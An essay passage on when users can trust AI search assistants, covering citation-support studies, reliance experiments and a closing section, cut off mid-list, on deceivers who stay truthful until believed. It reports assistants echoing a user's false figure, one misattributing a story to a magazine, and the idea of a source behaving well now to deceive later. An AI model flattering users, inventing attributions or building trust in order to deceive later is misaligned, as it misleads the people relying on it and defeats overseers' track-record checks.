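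With a search answer, someone writes a page, a search engine selects it, a model summarises it, and the user believes the summary. The answer can be true even if one of these steps goes wrong. Suppose a page from last winter lists a benefit's current rate as £86 and the proposed new rate as £90. A carer asks for the current rate, and the model takes £90 from the wrong column. Ministers have since adopted the proposal, so the answer is true. The page was accurate when its author wrote it, and the answer links to the right page. But if ministers had settled on £89, the model would still have told the carer £90.

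Where the chain begins also matters. *Testimony, Transmission, and Safety* (Horvath 2008) considers the principle that testimony can give knowledge only if someone in the chain had access to a reliable source other than testimony. Horvath imagines a country where everyone is blind and people tell one another nearly everything they know. They could never learn from one another that ripe bananas are yellow. He thinks the principle has exceptions, but his example is very unusual. A freak cosmic event makes a man say that audible sound waves occur, and his saying so makes it true. Saying that a benefit pays £90 doesn't make it true, so for the carer to know the amount, someone in the chain must have seen the official figure. If web pages copy their figures from one another, or from an assistant's earlier answers, perhaps nobody in the chain has seen it.

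*LaunderBench* (2026), a test for AI research agents, reserves the word "testimony" for reports from a source that directly established the fact. It classes a report as hearsay if the report has passed through an intermediary that did not establish the fact itself. Most search answers would be hearsay by this definition. The test requires agents to hedge when they have only hearsay. It also forbids "citation laundering", which is treating a long or circular chain of reports as independent first-hand support. An assistant would do this if it found a figure of £90 on five advice pages that had all copied the same press release, then presented the pages as five confirmations.

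A summary can also omit defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. If a page calls £90 a provisional rate and the summary leaves out "provisional", the carer doesn't learn from it that the rate may change. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that training will cause a similar loss, because it will preserve the general patterns of people's testimony better than it preserves who said what and what reasons there were to doubt it.

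### Corrections before and after the user reads

The closest counterpart to Frank is a filter, editor or fact-checker that would have corrected the answer if it had been false. Whether this makes the user's belief safe depends on when the correction would have come. Google says it designed AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, to appear where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* describes how the company checks that responses and links are accurate. If a check blocks a false draft before the user sees it, nobody makes a false statement, so Lackey's objection about timing doesn't apply. Madison's claim that a monitor can make the statement itself safe is therefore more convincing in this case than in Mary's.

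The protection depends on how reliably the check catches false answers. Suppose that 10 of every 100 drafts are false, and that a filter blocks eight of these and none of the true ones. Users will see 92 answers, two of them false, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 2%. That is a large improvement, but if the carer's answer had been false, it would still have had a one-in-five chance of reaching her, whereas Frank would have corrected Mary every time.

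Google's checks let some errors through. Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article, describes a test by the AI company Oumi in which about 9% of overviews gave the wrong answer. It also reports that the same query, entered twice within seconds, can produce one accurate answer and one inaccurate one. In such cases, the accurate answer is a very clear example of unsafe testimony.

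Other corrections come too late for the user who has already read the answer. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines by asking about false stories that foreign states had spread. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Microsoft's search engine stopped producing summaries for the failed queries after NPR shared them with the company, and Google said it had already updated some of its responses. These changes help people who ask later, but someone who read a false summary in July and never asked again would still believe it. She is worse off than Sonny, because Frank was in the same room and would have corrected Mary within seconds.

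Some corrections appear next to the answer. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the overview replied that there were no credible reports of his death. Just below it was a Daily Mail article headlined "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death". A headline like that can serve the same purpose as Frank for a reader who looks at it before making up her mind, but not for one who stops at the overview.

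### Links and hedges as signs of a good source

An assistant would resemble Ralph if it linked to a page whenever it found a good one and hedged otherwise. A user who knew this could, like Joan, believe only the confident, linked answers. Madison compares Joan to a card player whose dealer misreports his hand about half the time but bites his lip when, and only when, the hand is high. The player has noticed this, so when the dealer announces a full house and bites his lip, the player knows the dealer has one.

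In both examples the sign has to be present when the statement is reliable and absent when it isn't. Links in AI Overviews fail this test because they are always there. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 overviews for *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, and every one cited at least one page, with a median of eight. A user therefore can't tell from the presence of links whether an overview has a good source, just as Joan could learn nothing from Ralph's tone if he always sounded confident.

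Some hedges are more informative. When NPR and NewsGuard asked how many people had signed a petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT's answer included a warning that the figures appeared to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Meta AI did worse with a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The caveat that it could find no official confirmation didn't appear until the sixth paragraph, so someone who read only the first would have seen a confident attribution to a respectable source and no sign that anything was wrong.

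Older search tools were worse at showing when they lacked an answer. Fortune (2025) reported a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the article, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong and were generally bad at declining the ones they couldn't answer. Their developers have updated them since, but Kelly and colleagues' more recent tests still found hedges in only a minority of wrong answers, across all the developers whose models they tested.

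### What the user already knows

The friend in the red barn example doesn't need John to be reliable, because she knows which mistakes he could make and can rule them out. A carer may sometimes be in the same position. Suppose she knows that the benefit's rate has just risen and remembers the earlier rates of £81, £83 and £86. If outdated pages are the only likely source of error, any false answer will be one of those figures, and she will recognise it. When the assistant gives £90, she can safely believe it, even though the assistant might easily have given £86.

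Her belief is safe only if she knows enough to catch the mistakes that are likely in her case. Remembering the old rates won't help her if the assistant might also confuse the benefit with another one that pays £94. Her friend, who is new to caring and knows none of the old rates, could read the same true answer and form an unsafe belief. We can't tell the two women's situations apart from the assistant's accuracy rate.

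### A page that might have been a fake

A different carer asks how much a small local charity pays towards respite care. The charity's own page gives £200, and the assistant reports this correctly. But a fake page giving £500 very nearly ranked above the real one. People can make search assistants give false answers in this way with very little effort, as a BBC podcaster showed by inventing a hot-dog-eating championship.

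The carer is more like John, who was looking at a real barn but could easily have been looking at a fake one, than like the person who happened to notice the poster. On Madison's account of luck, one might compare her to that person because she was lucky that the assistant found the real page, but the page itself was reliable. However, if the fake page had ranked higher, the carer would have had a false belief about the grant, whereas someone who missed the poster would have had no belief about the play reading.

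It would help if the assistant could recognise a fake source. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models read news reports supporting a claim and then judged whether the claim was true. A model's prior knowledge seemed to matter most. The models accepted lies and truths at nearly the same rate when the claims were about invented people, about whom the models could have no prior knowledge. Gemini Pro accepted all 80 lies when three differently worded reports backed each one, and 76% of them when the three reports were identical. Llama 3.2 did the reverse, accepting 34% with different wording and 71% with identical wording. Neither pattern shows an ability to tell where the reports came from.

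The experiment tested how models judge text that the researchers gave them, so it doesn't measure how often a whole search system is misled by a fake page. The ranking system may move such pages down the results before the model reads them. But if the model does read one on a subject as obscure as a village charity, it probably has little other information to use. The carer's true belief that the grant is £200 is then safe only if the ranking system could not easily have put the fake page first.

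If we describe bases narrowly, as Williamson does, the assistant's answer can count as safe. If the basis is this particular page, by the charity's treasurer, the assistant could not easily have reported a false figure on that basis. Taken too far, though, this approach would make almost every true statement safe, and Pelling's definition would exclude almost none of them, because we can nearly always find some difference between the source that was right and the one that would have been wrong. Mary, for example, could say that her statement rested on seeing a full carton.

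The case is simpler if the page is true by accident. Suppose a website publishes guesses about hundreds of charities without contacting any of them, and its guess of £200 for one of them happens to be right. An assistant that summarises the page perfectly still passes on a statement that could easily have been false, and finding the same guess on sites that copied it doesn't make the statement any safer.

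### When the cited page does not support the answer

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery measured how often Google's AI Overviews make claims that their cited pages don't support. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending queries into Google. They used one of xAI's Grok models to split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. By this comparison, 11.0% of the claims were unsupported.

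| Verdict on the claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Supported only in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. (a page gave this time for the 2025 ceremony) |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (another page gave 2023) |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the pages described a flight around it without entering orbit) |
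| Not mentioned in any cited page | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale through AXS |

The true rate may be lower because Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from social media. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some pages, such as weather forecasts, had also changed before the researchers saved them. However, the Grok model's verdicts were rarely too harsh. Two people checked 100 of them, 20 of each kind, and disagreed with two, both of which were too favorable to the overview.

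Excluding climate, where weather forecasts distorted the result, the rate of support ranged from about 95% for health to 77% for jobs and education. The rate had little to do with the quality of the cited pages, so better sources alone would not fix the problem.

An unsupported claim can still be true. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports a study that measured correctness and support separately. Oumi ran hard factual questions from a published test through Google and examined 1,609 overviews produced with Gemini 3. The answer was correct in 91% of them, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Another 52% gave the correct answer but included at least one claim that the cited passages did not support. Oumi checked every statement in each overview, so the unsupported claim was often something other than the answer.

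Oumi found that 33% of individual claims lacked support, three times the rate in Xu and colleagues' study. Part of the gap may come from Oumi's harder questions. Another part probably comes from its method, because Oumi checked only the passages that Google's links pointed to, and a claim might have had support elsewhere on the page. Oumi also sells tools for detecting unsupported claims. Google objected that the test questions contained errors and did not resemble ordinary searches. The two results are closer for whole overviews. Xu and colleagues found full support in 42% of them, even though their overviews contained about 13 claims each and Oumi's only about three.

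The system's answers became more accurate without becoming better supported. On 158 questions that Oumi could compare across two versions, the share of correct answers rose from 89% with Gemini 2 to 94% with Gemini 3, while the share of overviews that were correct but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%.

Tools that search at length and write long reports have similar problems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews a 2025 test in which the share of claims supported by the cited pages ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In a 2026 test based on real requests from users of the search tool Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Neither test checks whether the cited web addresses exist.

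An answer's safety depends on where it actually came from. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) proposes that a model's report about its own internal state is evidence of that state only if the state helped to produce the report. Similarly, a recording of someone saying that it is raining is not evidence of today's weather, however sincere the speaker was, because today's weather played no part in producing it. This condition suggests testing a citation by changing the figure on the cited page and asking the same question again. If the answer wouldn't change, the page is not part of its basis, whether or not the page supports it.

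An answer can therefore be safe with a bad citation, or unsafe with one that looks good. If an assistant gives Paris as the capital of France and links to a recipe blog, the answer is as safe as it would have been without the link. When someone asked Google when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the overview gave 1987 and cited a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. If the overview had given the correct year, 1986, its answer would have been true and supported by the page, but still unsafe, because it could easily have given 1987 instead.

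A bad citation does more harm to a user who relies on it. Suppose the carer believes the benefit pays £90 because she assumes the linked government page gives that figure. The figure is right, but the page doesn't mention it. Like Smith in Gettier's example, she has inferred a true belief from a false one. If she opens the page, she will find the figure missing and can look for it elsewhere. If the page had supported the answer, opening it would have given her a new and better basis for her belief, even if the model had never used it.

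### The assistant as a reporter of what experts say

Ted Mark, a philosopher at Loyola Marymount University, offers an account of assistants that fits the page-to-user chain fairly well. In "Oratio Obliqua and the Grammar of Large Language Models", a talk at the UC Irvine conference, Mark treats a language model as a reporter of what some other speaker would say. On this account, a user is justified in believing something on the basis of a model's output if four conditions hold:

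1. The other speaker is an authority on the subject.
2. That speaker has asserted the thing in question somewhere.
3. The model reliably reports the content of that assertion.
4. The user justifiably believes that the model is a reliable reporter of it.

The account avoids the question of whether assistants have beliefs, since an interpreter can report a speech accurately without believing it. It works well when an assistant finds the government's notice and summarises it correctly. The department is the authority, the notice is its assertion, and the carer is justified if she has good reason to think that the assistant reports such notices faithfully. A filter that blocks unfaithful summaries would help meet the third condition, and hedges when the assistant has no source would help users meet the fourth.

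The charity's page is a harder case. The charity is an authority on its own grants and has stated the figure, which the assistant has reported correctly. Whether the assistant did so reliably depends on what the third condition covers. If it covers only summarising a page already chosen, the fake page that nearly ranked first is irrelevant, and the carer can be justified even though her belief is unsafe. If it also covers finding the right speaker, the assistant may fail the condition, because it could easily have reported the forger's figure as the charity's.

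An unsupported citation raises a different problem. Some authority may have asserted the figure of £90, which satisfies the second condition, but an assistant that produced the figure from its weights may not be reporting that authority or anyone in particular. Mark's phrase about what a speaker "would say" seems to allow for this, since a model could predict an expert's answer without having seen it. The second condition is stricter because it requires an actual assertion, so it excludes some good answers. If the carer asks what two benefits pay together and the assistant correctly adds £90 and £35, perhaps no authority has ever asserted the total of £125.

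Mark's conditions are meant to be enough for justification, but a user may be justified without meeting them all. For example, the carer who remembers the old rates can be justified in believing the answer of £90 without thinking the assistant is a reliable reporter, because she would have recognised the false answers it was likely to give.

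## When a user is justified in believing an assistant

A carer who reads in an assistant's answer that a benefit pays £90 a week usually can't tell whether the assistant took the figure from the right column, or whether a fake page nearly outranked the real one. Even if the figure is correct, facts like these can keep her belief from being knowledge. She can still be justified in believing it, as Smith in Gettier's example was justified in believing that Jones would get the job. Justification also matters more in practice, because she has to decide whether to believe the answer before she finds out whether it is true.

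Many people already trust AI assistants' answers. Which?, a British consumer organisation, surveyed 4,189 UK adults in September 2025. Laughlin, in *Can you trust AI?*, reports that about half of those who used AI trusted its answers to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, and so did two-thirds of frequent users. About one in six always or often relied on AI for financial advice, and one in five for medical advice. Frequent users may trust AI more because its answers have served them well, which would be a reason for trust. But they may instead use it more because they trusted it from the start, and that wouldn't be a reason to trust it.

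### Trust by default

Non-reductionists think a hearer may believe a speaker without positive reasons, as long as she has no defeater. Whether this right covers assistants depends on where it comes from. If it comes from the speaker's assurance, it probably doesn't cover them, because an assistant can't take responsibility for what it tells the user. Some providers also undercut any assurance by telling users to check the answers. Google, for example, told Which? that its Gemini app reminds users to double-check information.

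Default trust in an assistant is easier to defend if the right to believe testimony comes from its general tendency to be true. A model's answers derive from what people wrote, and most of what people write about familiar subjects is true. But *Grounding Without Corrective Control* argues that this history supports an answer only if the effects of people's corrections survive training. They are much more likely to survive for an answer about the capital of France than for one about a benefit rate that changed last month.

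If the right does extend to assistants, knowing that they sometimes invent things may not be enough to defeat it. We also know that passers-by sometimes give wrong directions, and we follow the directions anyway. A more specific reason for doubt is more likely to defeat the right. If the carer knows that rates have just gone up and that a model's training text lags behind, she has a defeater for an answer of £86 given without a search. A link to this month's official notice could remove that defeater.

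This seems about right for someone who knows how assistants go wrong. But a user who has never heard of training cut-offs has no such defeater, so the theory seems to justify her in believing £86 because she is ignorant. Some philosophers avoid this by also counting as defeaters any doubts a person ought to have had. The press has covered assistants' mistakes widely enough that most users probably ought to have some doubts, but it is less clear that they ought to know which questions are risky.

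### What fifty correct answers show

A reductionist holds that the carer needs positive reasons to believe the assistant, and the obvious one is a good track record. Suppose she checks fifty of its answers and all are correct. If its error rate on such questions were *e*, and the errors were independent, the chance of fifty correct answers in a row would be (1 − *e*)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when *e* is about 5.8%, so she can be 95% confident, in the statistician's sense, that the error rate is below about 6%.

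This doesn't establish that the assistant is very accurate. An assistant that is wrong 2% of the time would pass the test more than a third of the time, though one that is wrong 6% of the time would pass only about one time in twenty-two. A single mistake among the fifty answers would raise the limit to about 9%, and she would need 299 correct answers in a row to lower it to 1%.

The calculation also assumes that the answers she checked are like the ones she will rely on. People tend to check the answers that are easy to check and rely on the assistant for the rest. The carer can confirm a pharmacy's opening hours by walking past, but she may have no quick way to confirm how a part-time job affects her benefit.

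Suppose four-fifths of her questions are easy to check, and the assistant gets 1% of those wrong and 20% of the hard ones. If all fifty answers she checks are to easy questions, she has about a 60% chance of finding no mistakes. She might then conclude that the assistant is wrong less than 6% of the time, even though its error rate is 20% on the hard questions, where she most needs its help. If she checked fifty answers chosen at random from all her questions, she would have only about a 9% chance of finding no mistakes. If she checked ten hard ones, the chance would be about 11%. She would therefore learn more by taking ten hard answers to a benefits adviser than by checking fifty easy ones herself.

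Her record may also go out of date, a problem the philosopher Susan Schneider calls the challenge of diachronic justification in *Chatbot Epistemology* (2025). An update changes the system that produced the record, so findings about one version's reliability don't automatically apply to its successors, even if the product keeps its name. An old record is still some evidence, since developers usually try to make new versions more accurate. But new versions can also get worse in some respects, as when Claude Mythos 5.1 gave more incorrect answers than Mythos 5, and users may not notice. A good record is even weaker evidence if the source might be behaving well now in order to deceive later.

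The carer could add other people's tests to her own. Those tests cover far more questions than she could check, but she learns of them by testimony, so a reductionist will ask why she trusts the testers. She might have good reasons, such as their published methods or agreement between rival organisations. She would still need to find a test with questions like hers.

### Fluency, confidence and agreement

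Most users don't keep records of an assistant's accuracy, and judge an answer partly by how it sounds. This works to some extent with people. Someone who knows little about benefits will usually hesitate or get the terms wrong, so a fluent explanation is some evidence of knowledge. A language model writes fluently whether or not it has the facts right. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) surveys the ways we decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

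The carer can't judge an answer by its confident tone if the assistant's false answers sound confident as often as its true ones. Hedges can be hard to interpret as well. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that people use words such as "probably" fairly consistently, while language models likely don't. Someone who has learned what her doctor means by "probably" can't assume that an assistant's "probably" reflects the same chance of being right.

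An assistant's agreement with the user is perhaps the most misleading cue, because the user may have supplied the error. The consumer group Which? asked several assistants how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". An ISA is a tax-free savings account, and the allowance was £20,000. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure, but ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice on investing the full £25,000. A saver who believed the higher figure might take their answers as confirmation, although the assistants had only repeated what she told them.

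In the lecture *Credible LLMs* (2025), the philosopher Jörg Löschke argues that a credible adviser doesn't tell people what they want to hear or claim expertise it lacks. He also thinks users should add an AI's advice to their own reasons rather than let it replace them. He mainly wants to keep people in control, and the policy won't always make their beliefs more accurate, because a user with poor reasons of her own may reject a correct answer.

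### What people do with right and wrong answers

Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept wrong advice and under-reliance when they reject correct advice. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how explanations and links affect both. They gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions each, along with answers from an invented AI called Theta. Theta's answers, half of which were wrong, came with a paragraph of supporting details, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

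| Theta's answer | Answer alone | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, as a useful cue should. But the links were real and mostly led to accurate pages, so the result may not hold for assistants that cite pages that don't support their claims.

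People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because their own first guesses tended to be wrong. Kim and colleagues had kept only questions that fewer than half of an earlier group answered correctly. The table is therefore a poor guide to how people treat answers on subjects they know.

Contradictions within an explanation seemed to help people reject wrong answers. Theta claimed, for example, that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so part of the gap may be due to differences between the questions.

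Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link to the evidence. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. People who open links may also be more careful in other ways, so the links may not explain the whole difference. More worryingly, nearly two-thirds of those who opened a link still got the answer wrong.

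Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied conditions closer to ordinary use. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot whose initial answers were right for three questions and wrong for the other three. Participants could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 never opened one.

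Whether people checked depended much more on the person than on the question, and they were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more also agreed with this one more, whether it was right or wrong. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer, so they dismissed many correct answers as well as wrong ones. Their own reasons for doubt sometimes made them less accurate, which supports the worry about Löschke's advice.

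Yazan and colleagues also gave half the participants a warm version of the chatbot, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" The warm tone roughly doubled the odds that someone would agree with a wrong answer. The estimated effect on right answers was almost as large but not quite statistically significant. Warmth therefore seems more likely to increase agreement in general than to make wrong answers especially persuasive. The sample may be unusual, because most people left the study when they learned they had to install the extension.

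*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites research suggesting that users know about hallucinations but examine answers closely only when a mistake would be serious. That is a sensible way to use limited effort, but how serious a mistake would be is a poor guide to how likely it is. Prompting people to think harder has had modest results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people who had to examine the assumptions behind an AI's writing plan were the most accurate at judging whether its work contained errors. However, few of the differences in over-reliance and none in under-reliance were statistically significant.

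### Whether people end up with truer beliefs

In both of these question-answering experiments, the AI was wrong half the time, far more often than current assistants are on ordinary questions. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and their partners instead let people use real assistants. They first surveyed 2,499 eligible voters after the 2024 general election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote.

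In one experiment, 1,147 people researched two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral, and the others used a search engine. Before and after, everyone rated how much they agreed with true and false statements on all four subjects. Research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones, by similar amounts in both groups. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes and the search engine users about 20.

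The title's claim that chatbots work "as effectively" as search is a little stronger than the result supports. In the researchers' statistical model, doing research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences of up to 0.05 as negligible, so the interval includes differences they would not consider negligible.

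In further trials with 1,711 people, they instructed GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for one side. Neither instruction made a clear difference to what people believed. This is reassuring, though the conversations were short and covered subjects that many reliable pages discuss. The carer can infer that an assistant is probably a reasonable way to learn about climate change, but she can't infer much about how reliable it is on a rule that applies to a few thousand claimants.

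### Whether reliability is enough

According to reliabilists, the carer's belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, even if she doesn't know about any of these experiments. That process includes her decision to accept the answer, so a discerning user's beliefs could be more reliable than the assistant's answers.

Kim and colleagues' figures suggest that this filtering may add very little. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and users accept its right and wrong answers at the rates in the table for answers with both an explanation and links. The share of accepted answers that are true is then 0.9 × 0.799 / (0.9 × 0.799 + 0.1 × 0.769), or about 90.3%. With explanations alone, the share is 89.5%, slightly below the 90% users would get by believing everything. Users would probably filter better on subjects they know, but on unfamiliar ones their beliefs may be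 only about as reliable as the assistant.

A reliabilist can hold that a user is justified in believing an accurate assistant even if she is bad at spotting errors, because her belief still comes from a reliable process. Researchers who study reliance usually require more. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate assistant will mostly be right without having that ability, but she will go on believing the assistant if its accuracy drops.

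Schneider argues that chatbots don't meet reliabilist standards, mainly because they hallucinate and because their workings are a "black box". She was writing mostly about the models of August 2024, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on many kinds of question. The black box is not really an objection about reliability, since, as Schneider says, reliabilists think sight can justify a belief even if the person has no idea how the visual system works.

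Opacity matters more to internalists, who hold that what justifies a belief must be something the believer can become aware of. Schneider adopts a suggestion from Steven Gubka that a user would have to know four things, or trust experts who know them:

1. how the system generated the answer
2. where the system's "reasons" came from
3. that nobody had tampered with the system
4. how to trace the fault when an answer is wrong

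Ordinary users know none of this, and Schneider doubts that experts know enough either. She cites work in which Anthropic's researchers partly traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku did a simple sum. The steps they found differed from the ones Claude described when asked.

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) takes a more favorable view of reliability, arguing that language models come close to meeting the reliabilist standard because they reliably pass on information that people have already established. But they lack reflective justification, which requires access to good reasons for a belief, and Hila thinks only reflective justification produces knowledge. On this view, reliable assistants also create a risk, because people who can get correct answers without understanding them have less incentive to seek understanding.

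Hila's account of language models' reliability fits the current evidence better than Schneider's, at least for well-documented subjects. But neither argument shows that a user can't meet an internalist standard. Gubka's four conditions are very strict, and few patients could meet the equivalent conditions for their doctor's judgement. Hila allows that someone who doesn't understand why a claim is true can instead assess the reliability of its source. The carer has such reasons if she has checked the assistant on similar questions. If she opens the official notice and reads the figure, she is aware of a good reason to believe it and doesn't need to know how the assistant found it.

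### Whether a user could verify that an assistant is trustworthy

The philosopher Edward Craig argued that a good informant needs both competence and some detectable sign of it. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) applies this requirement to AI systems. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google propose what such signs might be. They say trustworthy AI agents should have three "verifiable" properties: demonstrable competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour.

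To show competence, an agent would have to pass expert-supervised tests with an agreed standard for each field. The tests would also check whether it keeps up with events. For example, an agent that learns that Leo XIV is the new pope should also revise what it reports about the Church's views. The carer can't run such tests, so she would have to take the testers' word for the results. If the testers were independent, their word could be a good reason for trust, much as a medical licence is. Schneider points out that outsiders often can't examine companies' closed models, and that the companies' own researchers may feel pressure not to publicise defects.

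Falsifiability would give the carer more to check. An agent would set out its evidence, explain how it weighed conflicting sources, and state what would make its conclusion wrong. If the agent specifies that the £90 figure comes from a notice dated this April and doesn't apply in Scotland, she can check the notice and tell whether the exclusion affects her. But she can't check whether the explanation describes how the system arrived at the figure. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that current models' written reasoning can be a plausible justification for an answer that was already determined.

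The hidden process often won't matter, since she can rely on the notice itself. It matters more when the answer depends on a judgement she can't repeat, such as which of two conflicting medical studies to believe.

The epistemic virtues include truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, and willingness to revise one's views. Marchal and colleagues count an agent as virtuous if it reliably behaves this way, whatever its internal states. The carer sees only how the assistant behaves with her. She could test it by asking about a benefit that doesn't exist, and if it described the benefit in detail, she would have good reason to doubt it. She would learn much less if it passed, because an assistant might admit ignorance about an invented benefit and still be overconfident about a real one.

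### Which checks add support

A check supports an answer if a wrong answer would probably have failed it. Suppose the carer thinks there is a 90% chance that £90 is correct, or odds of 9 to 1. If a check agrees, she should divide the chance of agreement if the answer is right by the chance of agreement if it is wrong, then multiply her odds by the result. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

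| Check that agrees with the answer | Chance of agreement if right | Chance of agreement if wrong | Chance the answer is right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same assistant, asked again | 98% | 90% | 90.7% |
| A different assistant | 90% | 30% | 96.4% |
| The current official notice | 99% | 1% | 99.9% |

Asking the same assistant again adds little evidence because it tends to repeat its mistakes, as the leading models did in Kelly and colleagues' test. Asking "are you sure?" may be no better, because models have sometimes retracted correct answers too. Yazan and colleagues found that people with high trust in chatbots tended to check answers by asking the same chatbot more questions and were less likely to look elsewhere.

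Agreement from a second assistant gives a user more reason to believe an answer, unless the two share the same mistakes, for example because both retrieved the same page. Which? suggests using Gemini together with Google's AI Overviews to "double source" information. Google makes both, but Which? found that their accuracy sometimes differed strikingly on the same question, so their agreement is some evidence that an answer is correct.

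Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted other AI sources were more accurate overall, and they suggest consulting such sources to check answers. But individuals were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI sources than they usually did. The overall difference may therefore arise because people who consult several assistants are already better at judging answers.

Visiting ordinary websites didn't predict accuracy in the experiment, partly because the researchers had chosen questions on which websites disagree. One was about which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. The expected answer was bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and many pages wrongly call it the first. A user who checks the chatbot's answer of "elephants" against one of those pages will find that they agree, but both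 may have got the mistake from the same source.

The carer can avoid this problem by checking the rate with the body that sets it. She should find the official notice through the government's website, because a link in the answer might lead to the outdated page that the figure came from. She also needs to check the notice's date and read the correct column. To check whether she is eligible, an adviser at the benefits office may be a better source than the notice, because the adviser can ask about circumstances she didn't think to mention to the assistant.

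## Deceivers who tell the truth until they are believed

Fifty correct answers are evidence that a source is reliable only if an unreliable source would probably have got some wrong. A careless source probably would have, but one that plans to deceive people later may take care to get all fifty right, since people rarely believe an important lie from someone they don't yet trust.

Suppose a carer finds an unfamiliar website about benefits. She thinks there is a 10% chance that its owner means to deceive readers at some point, and a 90% chance that the owner is honest and always accurate. She checks ten of its statements, and all are true. If deceivers lie half the time, a deceiver had a 1 in 1,024 chance of making ten true statements, so the chance that the owner is a deceiver falls to (0.1/1,024) / (0.1/1,024 + 0.9), or about 0.01%. But if deceivers tell the truth while they build credibility,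 a deceiver was as certain as an honest owner to make ten true statements, so the chance is still 10%.

She may not know how many deceivers are patient enough to do this. The table shows how much her answer depends on it.

| What deceivers do before the lie that matters | Chance that the owner is a deceiver after ten true statements |
|---|---|
| All of them lie half the time | 0.01% |
| One in ten always tells the truth, and the rest lie half the time | 1.1% |
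| Half always tell the truth, and the rest lie half the time | 5.3% |
| All of them always tell the truth | 10% |

Even if only one deceiver in ten is patient, the risk is about a hundred times what she would have calculated by assuming that none are. Checking more statements would hardly lower the risk, because the first ten checks have already ruled out nearly all the impatient deceivers.

A perfect record can count against a source. Suppose 10% of owners are patient deceivers who check everything and make no mistakes, while the rest are honest and get 5% of their statements wrong. A deceiver is certain to make ten true statements in a row, and an honest owner has about a 60% chance of doing so. Ten true statements in a row therefore raise the chance that the owner is a deceiver from 10% to about 16%.

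### When it pays an enemy to wait

Telling the truth has a cost for a deceiver, because it helps the person they want to harm. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, worked out when that cost is worth paying. In his model, a receiver depends on a sender for information over many rounds. The sender may be a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite, and the receiver doesn't know which. Each round goes as follows:

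1. The sender learns a fact that the receiver needs. Some rounds matter much more than others.
2. The sender reports the fact, truly or falsely.
3. The receiver decides how far to rely on the report and acts.
4. The receiver finds out whether the report was true and revises her opinion of the sender.

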